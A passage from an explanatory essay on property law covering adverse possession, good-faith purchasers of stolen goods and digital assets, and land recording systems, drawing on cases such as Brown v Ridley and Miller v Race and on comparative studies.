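The Morgans had been in Portland for only eight years when Tieu bought his lot. They won because the court added James's four years to their first six, which lawyers call tacking. Tacking requires privity, meaning that the earlier possessor knowingly passes on whatever interest they have to the later one. James had advertised his lot as fully fenced and clearly meant to sell the strip with it. A trespasser who moves in after another has left, or who drives the other out, starts again from zero. The law therefore still requires a chain of transfers, but in Oregon it has to reach back only ten years.

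The land's owner can also change while a trespasser is in possession. Pui Ho bought a house in Bristow, Virginia, in June 2005. A wire fence from the 1970s stood beyond her western boundary, and she claimed the land up to it. Ebne Rahman bought the neighbouring lot in 2010 and tore the fence down in March 2021. Virginia requires fifteen years of possession. Ho had more than fifteen years if the count began in 2005, but only about eleven if it restarted when Rahman bought the lot. The trial judge accepted Rahman's argument that time could not run against him before he owned the lot, and dismissed the case.

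Judge Glen Huff (2024), in *Pui Ho v. Ebne Rahman, et al*, reversed that decision for the Court of Appeals of Virginia. Somebody could always have sued Ho, first the seller and then Rahman, and a buyer takes over the seller's position with all its defects. Huff called the rule the mirror image of tacking. If a sale restarted the period, an owner could preserve an old claim indefinitely by selling the land to a relative every fourteen years.

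The limitation period starts again when the new owner could not have sued earlier. Suppose a widow has the right to live in a house for the rest of her life, after which it goes to her children. A squatter's years against the widow do not count against the children, because during her lifetime they had no right to evict anyone.

Rahman also argued that the law should protect him as a good-faith purchaser. Huff answered that this protection covers defects in the recorded chain of title, whereas adverse possession creates title outside that chain and leaves no document for a buyer to find. A buyer therefore has to inspect the land as well as search the deeds.

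Harvard Law School's *Tacking can establish adverse possession* instead attributes the result to buyers having notice of whatever an inspection would show. On Huff's reasoning, Rahman would lose even if he had inspected carefully and found nothing. An inspection can find nothing if a possessor who has already gained title stops using the land openly before a later buyer visits. An inspection is most useful while the period is still running. By Ho's account, Rahman knew in 2010 that the fence was on his land. He then had about ten years to sue her or give her written permission.

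The court in Huff left ownership of the land undecided and sent the case back for a trial, where Ho would have to prove every element by clear and convincing evidence.

### Does it matter what the possessor believed?

William Lutz bought two lots in Yonkers, New York, in 1912 and was soon growing vegetables on a triangle of land next door that he did not own. His brother Charlie lived on the triangle in a one-room house. Lutz also built a garage that extended a few inches over the boundary. In 1947 a neighbour, Joseph Van Valkenburgh, bought the triangle from the city after a tax foreclosure, and the next year he sued to have everything on it removed.

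New York's highest court ruled for Van Valkenburgh in 1952, by four votes to three. It found that the garden did not cover the whole triangle, but it also considered what Lutz had believed. Neither Charlie's house nor the garage helped Lutz, because he had known that the land under the house was someone else's and had thought that the land under the garage was his own. Callahan (1961), in *Adverse Possession*, remarked that on this logic only a person with no view about who owns the land could be a true adverse possessor.

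States still disagree about what the possessor must have believed. Among those that require a particular belief, most require the possessor to have sincerely and reasonably thought that the land was theirs. Oregon does, and it rejects anyone with a "conscious doubt". In one earlier Oregon case, a family lost because one of them testified that she had never known where the boundary was. The Morgans had given the boundary little thought, and the court treated this as certainty. The rule therefore favours people who never wonder about their boundaries over people who do. A few states require almost the opposite, that the possessor defied the true owner. Some of them reject anyone who has offered to buy the land, which is perhaps the most decent thing a possessor could do, because making an offer means admitting that somebody else owns it.

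California does not require the trespasser to have believed that the land was their own. New York now requires a reasonable basis for that belief, unless nobody could have identified the owner from the county's records.

In the 1980s the legal historian Richard Helmholz argued that judges favour honest possessors over knowing trespassers, regardless of the official rule. Roger Cunningham disputed this, and the two exchanged four articles about it. If Helmholz was right, courts in states that officially ignore the possessor's belief may still be taking it into account.

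Ellickson's point that only dishonest people go looking for land to take is a good reason to treat knowing trespassers differently from mistaken ones. But what a trespasser believed in the past is one of the hardest facts to check. Lutz died before the trial, so the court had to rely on his wife's testimony and on what he had said in an earlier suit about a path. Thomas Merrill proposed a compromise that would let knowing trespassers keep the land but make them pay for it, though a court would still have to decide who had known.

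### England's letter to the owner

Before October 2003, a squatter who had held registered land in England and Wales for twelve years gained the right to replace the owner on the register. The development company J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd lost land to a family called Graham under this rule. As HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4* explains, the House of Lords confirmed in *Pye v Graham* (2002) that a squatter need only intend to possess the land and keep others out, not to own it. The company complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which accepted that the old law was compatible with the right to property.

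The old law suited registered land poorly because the register already names the owner, so twelve years of possession was not needed as evidence of ownership. Schedule 6 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* (2002) replaced that law with a procedure.

1. After ten years of adverse possession, the squatter may apply to become the registered owner.
2. The registrar notifies the registered owner and others with an interest in the land, such as a mortgage lender.
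3. They have 65 business days to object, according to Pawlowski (2017). If nobody does, the squatter becomes the owner.
4. If somebody objects, the application fails unless the squatter meets one of three conditions.
5. If it fails and the squatter is still there two years later, the squatter may apply again, and this time an objection makes no difference. The owner can prevent this by going to court for possession in the meantime.

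A squatter meets the first condition if it would be unconscionable for the owner to evict them, for example because the owner encouraged them to build on the land and let them think it was theirs. The second applies if the squatter has some other right to the land, such as an inheritance not yet registered. For the third, the disputed land must adjoin the squatter's own, and the exact boundary must not have been formally fixed. The squatter or a predecessor must also have reasonably believed for at least ten years that the disputed land was theirs, and that land must have been on the register for more than a year.

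Under the old law, owners could lose their land by staying silent for twelve years, even if they didn't know a squatter was there. Now the registrar writes to the owner and asks whether they object. This is a much better test of whether owners care about their land, though someone who never opens the letter can still lose it. Lenders also have a strong reason to reply, because if nobody objects, the squatter takes the land free of any registered mortgage. A squatter who wins under one of the three conditions takes it with the mortgage still attached.

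The old twelve-year rule still applies to unregistered land. According to St John's Chambers' *About time*, about 89% of the land area of England and Wales is registered.

### Which ten years? *Brown v Ridley*

The condition about neighbours exists because English title plans normally show only a boundary's general position. The register can therefore establish who owns each of two neighbouring houses without establishing who owns the hedge between them.

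Mr Brown and the Ridleys owned neighbouring land in Consett, County Durham. A previous owner of the Ridleys' property had put up a fence and a hedge that enclosed a strip of Brown's land. The Ridleys bought their property in July 2004 and used the strip as garden, and later as part of the site for a new house. They believed it was theirs until about February 2018, when they learned otherwise during the planning process for the house. They applied to be registered as the strip's owners on 20 December 2019, and Brown objected.

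The act requires reasonable belief for ten years or more "of the period of adverse possession ending on the date of the application". If "ending" describes the ten years of belief, the belief must last until the day of the application. If it describes the period of adverse possession, any ten years within that period are enough.

| Reading | Years that count | Reasonable belief in those years | Who gets the strip |
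|---|---|---|---|
| The last ten years | December 2009 to December 2019 | About 8 years | Brown |
| Any ten years of the possession | July 2004 to December 2019 | More than 13 years | The Ridleys |

The first tribunal ruled for the Ridleys. The Upper Tribunal ruled for Brown because it considered itself bound by *Zarb v Parry* (2011), in which the Court of Appeal had assumed the stricter reading without hearing argument about it.

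In February 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Ridleys. The court's *Press Summary of Brown v Ridley and another* (2025) explains that the stricter reading would have made the condition almost useless. People who think they own a strip have no reason to apply for it until they find out that they don't, and by then the stricter reading would already have defeated their claim.

Brown's side suggested that a court could overlook a delay of a month or two as trivial. Lord Briggs replied that an application takes professional advice, probably a survey, and evidence about years of possession. He said the time needed was a matter of substance, and the act did not provide for it. Wiss-Carline (2026), in *Brown v Ridley [2025] UKSC 7* also quotes his grammatical point that the words about the application date naturally describe the possession.

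The decision makes practical sense, but it can require a tribunal to examine older history. A family that reasonably believed it owned a strip from 2005 to 2015, and has known the truth ever since, could still apply in 2035 if it stayed in possession. The tribunal would then have to decide what it was reasonable to think twenty or thirty years earlier. Brown's side raised this difficulty, and St John's Chambers replies that evidence gets worse with time in most litigation. That is true, but a rule based on long possession is supposed to avoid the problem. Neighbours can avoid it more cheaply by having the exact boundary fixed while they are still on good terms.

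### How common is the doctrine?

*Adverse Possession Laws in 203 Jurisdictions* (Chang, 2022) found that 177 of the 203, or 87%, have some form of acquisitive prescription for land. China, Singapore and Pakistan are among the other 26. China's drafters deliberately left acquisitive prescription out of the 2020 civil code, and a Pakistani court had earlier held that adverse possession is contrary to Islam.

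Chang divides the rules into two kinds. Under a registration-based rule, people gain ownership after the registry has listed them as owner or held their deed for a set period. Nearly all such rules also require possession. Under a possession-based rule, people can gain ownership without having registered it or a deed. In his detailed count, 5 jurisdictions have only registration-based rules, 94 have only possession-based rules, 31 have both and 26 have neither. These add up to 156, so 47 of the 203 jurisdictions are unaccounted for.

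The missing jurisdictions are probably American states. A footnote gives 172 jurisdictions with possession-based rules, which is 177 minus the 5 that have only the other kind. The detailed count gives 94 + 31 = 125, so the difference is again 47. This matches the number of American states other than California, New York and Louisiana, which he appears to count individually. His table of possession-based rules adds up to 127, but two of its entries are one higher than the figures in his text, and correcting them gives 125. The total of 177 is therefore consistent with the rest, but the percentages based on the smaller groups are approximate.

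Of the 127 jurisdictions in the table, 88 eventually allow even a knowing trespasser to become the owner, and 75 never require a document that claims to transfer the land.

### Is possession still a good test where registers work?

Chang argues that long possession does not justify making a trespasser the owner. He judges the rules by economic efficiency, so a rule that takes land from its owner must either move land to people who value it more or make ownership cheaper to establish. He finds little evidence that squatters value land more. People grow attached to what they use, but owners were attached to the land too, and experiments have not clearly separated the effect of possession from that of ownership. An owner has also paid for the land and chosen not to sell it, while a squatter has never shown a willingness to pay anything.

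Chang argues that the doctrine lowers the cost of establishing ownership on a few plots by clearing up old claims, but gives every buyer something extra to check. If checking for squatters adds $100 to each of 1,000 sales, the doctrine would have to save $100,000 on the plots with old claims to break even. The true extra cost may be lower, since most buyers would visit the land anyway. The doctrine is even harder to defend where there is a reliable register, because someone who occupies a whole plot for twenty years could easily have looked up who owned it.

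Chang would keep protection for buyers whose purchase had a hidden legal defect, such as a seller who was mentally ill on the day of the sale. They would need good faith, a document that appeared to transfer the land and an entry in the registry, but not possession. Someone in Francis Bevilacqua's position, with a recorded deed from a bank that had foreclosed too early, might become the owner this way if he had no reason to suspect the defect. Sixteen jurisdictions have such a rule, with periods of at least five or ten years, which Chang considers too long. He thinks Finland and Costa Rica come closest to the right law. Honest squatters with no such document would get compensation for the value they had added, but not the land.

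This is a strong case against giving whole plots to strangers, but Chang leaves out boundary disputes. He thinks they need a separate rule, which 52 jurisdictions have, and he accepts that Americans use adverse possession mostly to settle them. His argument therefore doesn't cover the strips in Portland, Bristow and Consett. Even an excellent register may not show where a fence should stand, and people rely on the fence when they build driveways, sewers and houses. A state that abolished adverse possession without creating a rule for boundaries would lose the part of the doctrine that does the most good. One possible replacement is the forced sale that the New Jersey court suggested in *Mannillo*, which would at least pay the owner.

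Chang also accepts possession-based rules where registries work badly, as many do. In World Bank data from 2016, only 30 of 123 countries had registered all their private land. When entries are incomplete or officials take bribes, fifteen years of peaceful occupation may be better evidence of ownership than a certificate. Chang's research assistant from Colombia told him that owners there put up large signs saying their property was not for sale, because others could transfer and register it without their consent. In Peru, Erica Field found that giving households legal title cut by 36% the share that kept someone at home to guard the property. In such places the doctrine often confirms the real owner's title instead of taking it away. Chang would still limit it to people who honestly believe the land is theirs.

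Other defences do not depend on efficiency, and Chang says lawmakers who want to keep the doctrine should rely on one of them. Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal defend it partly because it can move land from people who have plenty to people who have little. That may be a good aim, but the usual requirements are a poor way to pursue it, since none of them concerns either side's wealth. The Lutz family, who had little money, had gardened their triangle of land for more than thirty years, but they lost it to a neighbour who had bought it at a tax sale. Repose is a better non-economic reason, since losing a long-standing home can harm people in ways that compensation does not repair. This justifies protecting families who live on the land much more strongly than it justifies protecting someone who hunts in another person's forest.

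## When does an innocent buyer defeat the true owner?

An honest buyer can sometimes become the owner of somebody else's painting within a day, even though the seller had no right to sell it, whereas a trespasser may need ten or fifteen years to become the owner of a strip of garden.

Suppose a rogue gets hold of a collector's painting, sells it to an honest stranger for a fair price and disappears with the money. The collector wants the painting back and the stranger wants to keep it, so with the rogue gone, the two honest people face each other in court. Dari-Mattiacci, Guerriero and Huang (2016), in *The Property-Contract Balance*, recall that an old textbook called this dispute the "eternal triangle of the law". *Appraising the Market Overt Exception* quotes the English judge Lord Justice Denning, who asked in 1957 "which of the two innocent parties is to suffer".

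Under nemo dat, the buyer bears the loss. Whether a buyer can avoid this depends partly on how honestly they bought, but often more on how the owner lost possession of the thing and what kind of thing it is.

### What makes a buyer innocent

A good-faith purchaser gives value, acts honestly and has no notice of anyone else's better right. People who received the thing as a gift don't qualify, since they lose only a windfall if they have to return it. In most American states, the buyer must also follow reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing.

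A buyer who knows about the owner's claim has actual notice. A buyer has inquiry notice if they know something that would make a sensible person ask questions, such as that a Chagall is on sale for $500 in a car park. Courts treat that buyer as knowing whatever the questions would have revealed. Constructive notice covers what a proper search of the public records would have shown, even if the buyer never searched. Most goods have no public record, so constructive notice matters mostly for land, where it helps decide between rival deeds. Courts may also treat buyers as knowing what their agents knew.

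Good faith depends on what the buyer knew at the time of the purchase, so somebody who hears about the fraud a week after paying for the painting is still a good-faith purchaser. The test therefore replaces the painting's whole history with a much narrower question about one person on one day. That question is still partly about a state of mind, and it can be expensive to answer, as the trial over the Pissarro in Madrid showed. It also matters a great deal who has to prove good faith. In the data that Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues use, about 27% of jurisdictions make buyers prove it, and the others presume it.

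Buyers may also know more than anyone can prove. In the market that Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues model, honest dealers can charge more than dealers in stolen goods, so buyers can read a low price as a warning. But good faith in the model depends on a separate warning sign that a court can verify, not on the price. A buyer who has guessed from the price that the goods are stolen can therefore still pass the legal test.

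### How one honest purchase protects later buyers

A good-faith purchaser who gains good title can pass it on to anyone, even someone who knows about the earlier fraud. Lawyers call this the shelter rule, because the earlier buyer's good title protects the later buyer. If a newspaper reported, a month after the honest sale, that the rogue had tricked the collector out of the painting, every reader would have notice of the fraud. Without the shelter rule, none of them could safely buy the painting from the honest buyer. The rogue, however, can't gain the rule's protection by buying the painting back.

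The shelter rule shortens the chain of title that matters. In the earlier example of a house that had changed hands 50 times, protecting the thirtieth buyer against every earlier claim would raise the chance of good title from about 61% to about 82% (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). The expiry of a limitation period has much the same effect but takes years, while a protected purchase works immediately.

### One painting, five ways to lose it

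American law on the sale of goods distinguishes between owners who were robbed and owners who were tricked. The main rule is section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Every state except Louisiana has adopted the code's part on sales. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-403* is that state's version of the rule.

A thief has void title, which means no title at all, and so cannot pass title on. A fraudster who persuades an owner to sell has voidable title. The owner agreed to the transfer and may cancel it because of the fraud, but until then the fraudster can give good title to a good-faith purchaser. Under section 2-403 this is true even if the owner mistook the fraudster for somebody else, accepted a cheque that bounced, or agreed to a cash sale and was never paid, and even if the criminal law punishes the fraud as theft.

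Under the section's separate rule for entrustment, an owner who leaves goods with a merchant who deals in goods of that kind gives the merchant power to transfer the owner's rights to an ordinary customer. The customer gets those rights even if the owner told the merchant not to sell or the merchant committed a crime by selling.

In each row of this table, an honest buyer pays a fair price for the collector's painting.

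| What happened | What the seller could pass on | Who keeps the painting |
|---|---|---|
| A burglar took it and sold it | Nothing | The collector |
| The collector sold it for a cheque that bounced, and the fraudster resold it | Good title | The buyer |
| The collector left it with a gallery for a valuation, and the gallery sold it | The collector's title | The buyer |
| The collector left it with a framer who doesn't deal in paintings, and the framer sold it | Nothing | The collector |
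| A burglar left it with a gallery, and the gallery sold it | The burglar's title, which is nothing | The collector |

The painting looks the same to the gallery's customer whether the collector or a burglar brought it in. The customer owns it if the collector did, but has only a claim against the gallery for the money if a burglar did. The American rule therefore still requires much of the inquiry into history. An honest buyer can check everything that can be checked in the gallery and still lose the painting because of a burglary ten years earlier.

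The usual justification for protecting the buyer after entrustment or fraud, but not after theft, is that the owner chose to deal with the person who took the painting. This is persuasive for entrustment, since an owner can ask around before leaving a valuable picture with a dealer. It is weaker for fraud, because an owner who accepts a convincing forged banker's draft may have been more careful than one who left a window open to a burglar, yet only the burglary victim gets the painting back.

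English judges draw the line between void and voidable title slightly differently. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965), a man sold his Jaguar for a cheque that bounced, and told the police and the Automobile Association as soon as he found out. The Court of Appeal held that this cancelled the sale, so a finance company that later bought the car in good faith lost it, even though it didn't know about the report. In *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003), a rogue used another man's driving licence to get a car on hire purchase and sold it to Norman Hudson. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the rogue had no title at all, so Hudson lost. Section 2-403, by contrast, protects a buyer whose seller acquired the goods by lying about his own identity.

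A possessor whose title is void still has rights against anyone without a better title. LCCSA's *Jason Paul Costello v Chief Constable of Derbyshire Constabulary* (2001) summarises a ruling that this protection covers possession gained by theft. The police had to return a stolen car to a man who knew it was stolen, because nobody could find the owner.

### Markets, shops and three European codes

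For centuries England had a more generous rule for buyers. Anyone who honestly bought goods in an open market, or market overt, became the owner even if the goods were stolen. Sir William Blackstone, quoted in Law.asia's *Stolen goods*, defended the rule in the eighteenth century, arguing that "otherwise all commerce between man and man must soon be at an end". The rule also made some sense for owners while markets were few and local, because a victim could look for the goods at the nearest one.

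By the twentieth century the market overt rule mainly produced odd results. In *Reid v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1973), a dealer had bought a pair of stolen candelabra at a London street market before sunrise. He lost them because the Court of Appeal held that the rule covered only sales in daylight. Parliament abolished the rule in 1994. An honest buyer of stolen goods in England must now usually wait out the six-year limitation period.

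The European codes start from the buyer's possession and make exceptions for owners. In France, possession of goods in good faith counts as title, but a theft victim has three years to reclaim them. In Germany, an honest buyer normally becomes the owner at once. If the goods were lost or stolen, the buyer instead needs ten years of possession in good faith, except for money and goods sold at public auction. Italy protects honest buyers of most goods immediately, even when the goods are stolen.

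Legal systems differ on this question, so who owns an object that crosses a border can depend on which country's law applies. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), thieves took works of art from a house in England and sent them to Italy, where a marquis bought them. When he later sent them to London for auction, their former owner recognised them. An English judge held that Italian law governed the marquis's purchase because the works were in Italy when he bought them.

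Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero (2019), in *Divergence and Convergence at the Intersection of Property and Contract*, compare five countries by how long it takes an honest buyer to become the owner. They treat goods as embezzled when the owner entrusted them to someone who then sold them without permission.

| | Stolen goods | Embezzled goods, private sale | Embezzled goods, professional seller |
|---|---|---|---|
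| United States | Never | Never | At once |
| Denmark | Never | At once | At once |
| Turkey | 5 years | At once | At once |
| France | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Italy | At once | At once | At once |

The entry "Never" is too strong for the United States, because a possessor in New Jersey can become the owner of stolen paintings when the limitation period ends. The French entry for embezzled goods also looks doubtful, because the code's three-year exception mentions only lost and stolen things.

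Some countries require an owner who reclaims stolen goods to compensate the buyer. If the buyer bought them in a market, at an auction or from a professional seller, the owner must pay the purchase price in France and the market price in Turkey. About 31% of the jurisdictions in the study have some such rule for stolen goods bought from commercial sellers, and about 16% have one for private sales. No jurisdiction requires a buyer who keeps the goods to compensate the owner.

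### Why stolen money is different

On the night of 11 December 1756 a robber held up the English mail and took a banknote for £21 10s that William Finney had posted. The next day an innkeeper called Miller accepted the note in the ordinary course of business and gave full value for it. Finney had asked the Bank of England to stop payment. When Miller presented the note, a clerk named Race would neither pay it nor give it back, so Miller sued him.

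The robber had no title, so under nemo dat Miller had none either. But in *Miller v Race* (1758) Lord Mansfield ruled for Miller. He reasoned that people used banknotes as money, and that an owner can't recover stolen money from somebody who has taken it honestly and for value. Money has to circulate, and it couldn't if every innkeeper had to ask each guest where a banknote had come from. Mansfield rejected the common explanation that owners can't recover stolen coins because nobody can tell them apart, and Finney could in fact identify his note.

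Money also avoids one of the main drawbacks of protecting buyers. A collector who loses a family portrait may value it far more than the buyer does, and cash won't make up the difference. But nobody values one £20 note more than another, so protecting the owner's right to the note's value is as good as protecting his right to the note itself. Finney's loss was exactly £21 10s, and an equal payment from the robber would have compensated him fully.

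Courts extended similar protection to negotiable instruments, which are transferable written promises or orders to pay, such as promissory notes and cheques. Someone who takes one in the proper form, for value, in good faith and without notice is a holder in due course. Such a holder takes it free of earlier owners' claims and can usually collect the money even if the goods it was meant to pay for never arrived. English judges also relaxed the test of good faith for these instruments, and since *Goodman v Harvey* (1836) carelessness alone has not been enough to defeat an honest holder.

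### Buyers of bitcoin and other digital assets

American states have begun to extend this protection to digital assets through Article 12, which was added to the Uniform Commercial Code in 2022. The Delaware Code's *Controllable Electronic Records* contains Delaware's version, and the New York State Senate publishes New York's matching rule. A person controls an electronic record if they can enjoy substantially all of its benefit, keep others from doing so, and transfer those powers. For a bitcoin, that normally means holding the private key, a secret number that authorises transfers.

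Someone who obtains control of a record for value, in good faith and without notice of a property claim is a qualifying purchaser and takes the record free of all such claims. A hacker who steals bitcoin can therefore pass good title to an honest buyer, as the robber did with Finney's banknote. A lender's public filing of its claim does not count as notice, so buyers don't have to search for filings. The Maine Legislature's summary calls this "an attribute of negotiability", and Mondaq's *Green Grass and High Tides for Crypto* notes that the parallel with negotiable instruments is deliberate.

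The protection usually covers only the record. If a digital token stands for a painting, a qualifying purchaser takes the token free of other claims, but any claim to the painting survives unless some other law removes it. A thief therefore can't launder a stolen painting just by issuing a token for it. The main exceptions are certain rights to payment, which pass with the record.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, takes a similar approach in its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law, adopted in May 2023. Under the Principles, an innocent acquirer takes a digital asset free of conflicting ownership claims, although each state keeps some freedom to define who is innocent, as Shearman & Sterling's *UNIDROIT Publishes Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law* explains.

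Buyers of bitcoin may need this protection too, even though a public blockchain preserves every transfer of every bitcoin since the first. Few paintings have such a complete history, but the blockchain shows only that coins moved from one address to another, so a theft looks the same as a sale. Nozick's snapshots of the watch have the same gap. The record may still matter if a victim has publicly identified an address as holding stolen coins, because a court could well find that a professional trader who bought from that address had notice.

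English law is less settled. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that the new act confirms that a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim such as a debt. But Parliament left it to the courts to decide which assets qualify and what rights people have in them, so English law has no equivalent of the American rule on qualifying purchasers.

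In March 2026 the High Court decided *Yuen v Li*, a dispute over more than 2,300 bitcoin worth between £160 million and £180 million. Stephenson Harwood's *Crypto and conversion* reports that the judge struck out the claim for conversion, the usual English claim against someone who has wrongly dealt with another person's goods. DLA Piper's *Conversion and Cryptoassets* (2026) explains that conversion requires interference with physical possession, which is impossible with bitcoin, but that victims can still claim ownership of the coins.

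The ruling probably helps innocent buyers more than it seems to. Conversion doesn't depend on fault, so an honest buyer of a stolen car can be liable to its owner. The ruling removes that risk for buyers of stolen bitcoin. The New Law Journal predicts that victims will instead rely mainly on equity, the body of rules developed by the English Court of Chancery. Equitable claims have traditionally failed against a good-faith purchaser of legal title. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* cites decisions from 2023 and 2024 which found that a crypto exchange may become such a purchaser when it puts a customer's coins into a pooled wallet and credits the customer's account. If so, a thief may be able to defeat the victim's claim to the coins by depositing them with an exchange.

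### Who could have prevented the loss more cheaply?

Economists usually ask who can avoid the dispute at less expense. Owners can install alarms and choose their dealers carefully, and buyers can ask where a painting came from. Buyers have more reason to ask if owners always recover their property, and owners have more reason to take precautions if buyers always keep what they buy. In *Variety and Uniformity in the Treatment of the Good-Faith Purchaser*, Levmore (1987) thought reasonable people could disagree about the best balance, which would explain why countries that mostly agree about theft disagree about innocent buyers.

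Schwartz and Scott (2011), in *Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase*, argue that no rule can give both the owner and the buyer the right incentives. Each takes the best precautions when facing the full loss of a painting, but the full loss can't fall on both of them.

Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose a painting is worth $100,000, a $4,000 alarm would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 5%, and owners trace 40% of stolen paintings. The table gives the owner's expected cost, including the price of the alarm.

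| Rule | Without the alarm | With the alarm | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can always recover | $6,000 | $7,000 | No |
| The buyer always keeps the painting | $10,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Only a careful owner can recover | $10,000 | $7,000 | Yes |

The alarm prevents an expected loss of $5,000 to either the owner or an innocent buyer, so it is worth its price. But an owner who can recover the painting saves only $3,000 by installing the alarm, because the other $2,000 of the benefit goes to the buyer who would otherwise have had to give the painting back.

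Buyers have the same problem. Suppose 2% of the paintings on offer are stolen and a thorough check costs $1,000. The check would prevent an expected loss of $2,000. But if owners trace only 40% of stolen paintings, the buyer's own expected loss is $800, so the buyer skips the check. Under the American rule for stolen goods, then, neither the owner nor the buyer takes a precaution that would have been worth taking.

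Schwartz and Scott would let owners recover only if they had taken reasonable care, which is the last row of the table. Owners would buy the alarm and still have a reason to search for the painting, but buyers would go on checking too little. The proposal would also cover owners who had handed their goods to a fraudster or a dealer. Its weakness is that a court would have to decide how well the owner had guarded a painting before a theft that may be decades old, the kind of inquiry that made New Jersey's discovery rule so demanding. Schwartz and Scott answer that fixed indicators of carelessness could replace a vague standard. A rule based only on whether the owner had an alarm and reported the theft within a month, for example, would be fairly easy to apply, though it would sometimes punish careful owners who had protected their property in other ways.

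Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues conclude that stronger legal protection can make owners either more or less careful. Owners who may recover stolen goods have less need to guard them. But buyers also pay less for anything suspicious when owners can reclaim it, so theft earns less and thieves try less hard. A cheaper lock may then be enough, which makes guarding the goods more attractive. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues prefer to compare how much the buyer and the owner value the thing. Market buyers, unlike squatters, have shown that they are willing to pay the price, while some owners would have sold at that price. On average, they argue, the buyer is likely to value it more.

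This may be true of stolen bicycles, but it is much less convincing for the things people fight over in court. If an owner has spent twenty years looking for a family portrait, that is good evidence that they value it highly. Contrary to the model, Schwartz and Markovits (2019) conclude in *Who Owns What?* that letting victims recover from good-faith purchasers is more efficient than the European rule.

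### What 126 jurisdictions do

To find out why the rules differ, Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero sent questionnaires to local property experts and collected the rules of 126 jurisdictions for 1981 to 2011. They asked what the codes provide and how courts apply the law. They measured the original owner's protection by the number of years before a good-faith buyer owns the goods, with zero for immediate ownership and 30 for never.

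Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues report results for the 77 jurisdictions where they could also measure culture and law enforcement. On average, an honest buyer of stolen goods has to wait about 13 years to defeat the owner's claim after a private sale, 11 after buying in a public market, 9.4 after buying from a professional, and 8.6 after an auction. Jurisdictions vary widely, and the averages are higher because those where the buyer never wins are counted as 30 years.

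The study measured culture by survey answers about trust and respect for other people, and enforcement by the number of police and professional judges per 100,000 inhabitants. Owners had more protection in places with more trust and less enforcement. A one-point rise on the trust index (roughly one standard deviation) was associated with about 3.4 more years before an honest possessor became the owner. A similar rise on the enforcement index was associated with about 4.1 fewer years. Together, the two indexes explained about a fifth of the variation in owners' protection.

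Countries that are better at returning stolen goods tend to protect buyers more, which seems backwards. The paper's explanation assumes that buyers value the goods more than owners do. If so, efficient police and courts applying an owner-friendly rule will move many goods to people who value them less, so such a country does better to protect buyers. Protecting buyers matters less where most dealers are honest, because few sales involve stolen goods. If owners usually value their things more than buyers do, the argument about enforcement fails, though the pattern in the data remains.

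The pattern could also have other causes. Having many police may be a response to crime as well as a sign of good enforcement, and secure property may make people more trusting. The researchers therefore used features of language, such as whether speakers can leave out the word for "I", as stand-ins for culture, because languages change slowly and modern property law can't have caused their grammar. But countries that share a language often share a legal history, and statistical controls may not fully remove its influence. No country in the data made a relevant reform in those thirty years, so the study can't show whether changing the rule would reduce theft.

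The agreement between countries is perhaps more informative than the disagreement. Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero found that nearly all legal systems in their sample, which a coding error about Taiwan reduced to 125, protect buyers at least as well when goods are embezzled as when they are stolen, and at least as well in commercial sales as in private ones. This fits the argument about easy precautions. An owner can choose a trustworthy dealer more easily than deter an unknown burglar, and a shop's customer can reasonably expect the shop to have checked the goods.

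### Splitting the loss, or asking the owner to register

All these rules give the painting to one person and, at best, a claim for money to the other. Chang (2018), in *247 Jurisdictions in the World Get the Good-Faith Purchase Problem Wrong*, counted at least 23 variants and thought a market overt rule came closest to giving everyone the right incentives to take care. If neither the owner nor the buyer had been careless, Chang would give each a half share in the painting and hold an auction between them. If the owner would pay up to $120,000 for the whole painting and the buyer up to $80,000, the owner would outbid the buyer and pay for the other half. The painting would go to the person who valued it more, and the two would share the loss.

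With the auction, a court doesn't have to guess how much the painting means to anyone. But the auction favours people with money, and it makes the victim of a theft pay for half of their own property. Merryman (2008), in *The Good Faith Acquisition of Stolen Art*, thought proposals to split the loss seemed bound to fail, and had more hope for laches combined with the Art Loss Register, a database of missing works.

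*The Riddle of the Good Faith Purchaser* (Crawford, 2025) argues that the law should aim mainly to discourage theft, because justice can't settle a dispute between two people who have both behaved well. For goods that suit a register, Crawford would let owners recover from a good-faith purchaser only if they had registered the goods beforehand. Owners would then have a reason to register, buyers would have a reason to check, and thieves would struggle to sell registered goods. A buyer could search a database to find out whether a painting was safe to buy, but few people would register something like a fur coat.

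## How is ownership proved where only deeds are recorded?

Land is better suited than fur coats to the kind of register Crawford has in mind, and Massachusetts passed a law on recording land sales as early as 1640. But in most of the United States the public record contains only copies of documents, and recording a document proves little about whether it is valid. In 2008 the New York *Daily News* drew up a deed transferring the Empire State Building to a company called Nelotis Properties. According to Open Casebook's *24 Recording Acts*, the deed had a fake notary stamp and listed Fay Wray, the star of *King Kong*, as a witness. The city's clerks recorded it without checking any of this.

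Where only deeds are recorded, the official in charge normally receives and files documents, collects fees and keeps an index, as LawShelf's *The Recording Acts Introduction* explains. The office does not decide whether the seller owned the land. A court does that later if somebody sues, and it treats the recorded deeds as evidence. The newspaper's deed therefore transferred nothing, just as Francis Bevilacqua's recorded deed from the bank did not make him an owner.

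People still have a strong reason to record, because a buyer who doesn't may lose the land to a later buyer. Arruñada explains in *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent* that courts rank competing claims by the date of recording, not the date of the contract, and that early registers in Scotland, France and Spain stayed incomplete because they lacked this rule.

### Searching the indexes

County offices usually index documents by people's names. The grantor index lists those who transferred an interest in land, and the grantee index lists those who received one. Some old indexes are handwritten and group names only by their first letter, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center. An index entry gives only the document's volume and page.

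Timothy Hartig bought a house in Evansville, Indiana, from Sean Holmes in 1995. A full search before the purchase would have gone roughly like this:

1. Look up Holmes in the grantee index. It shows a deed to him from John Connell, recorded on June 8, 1994.
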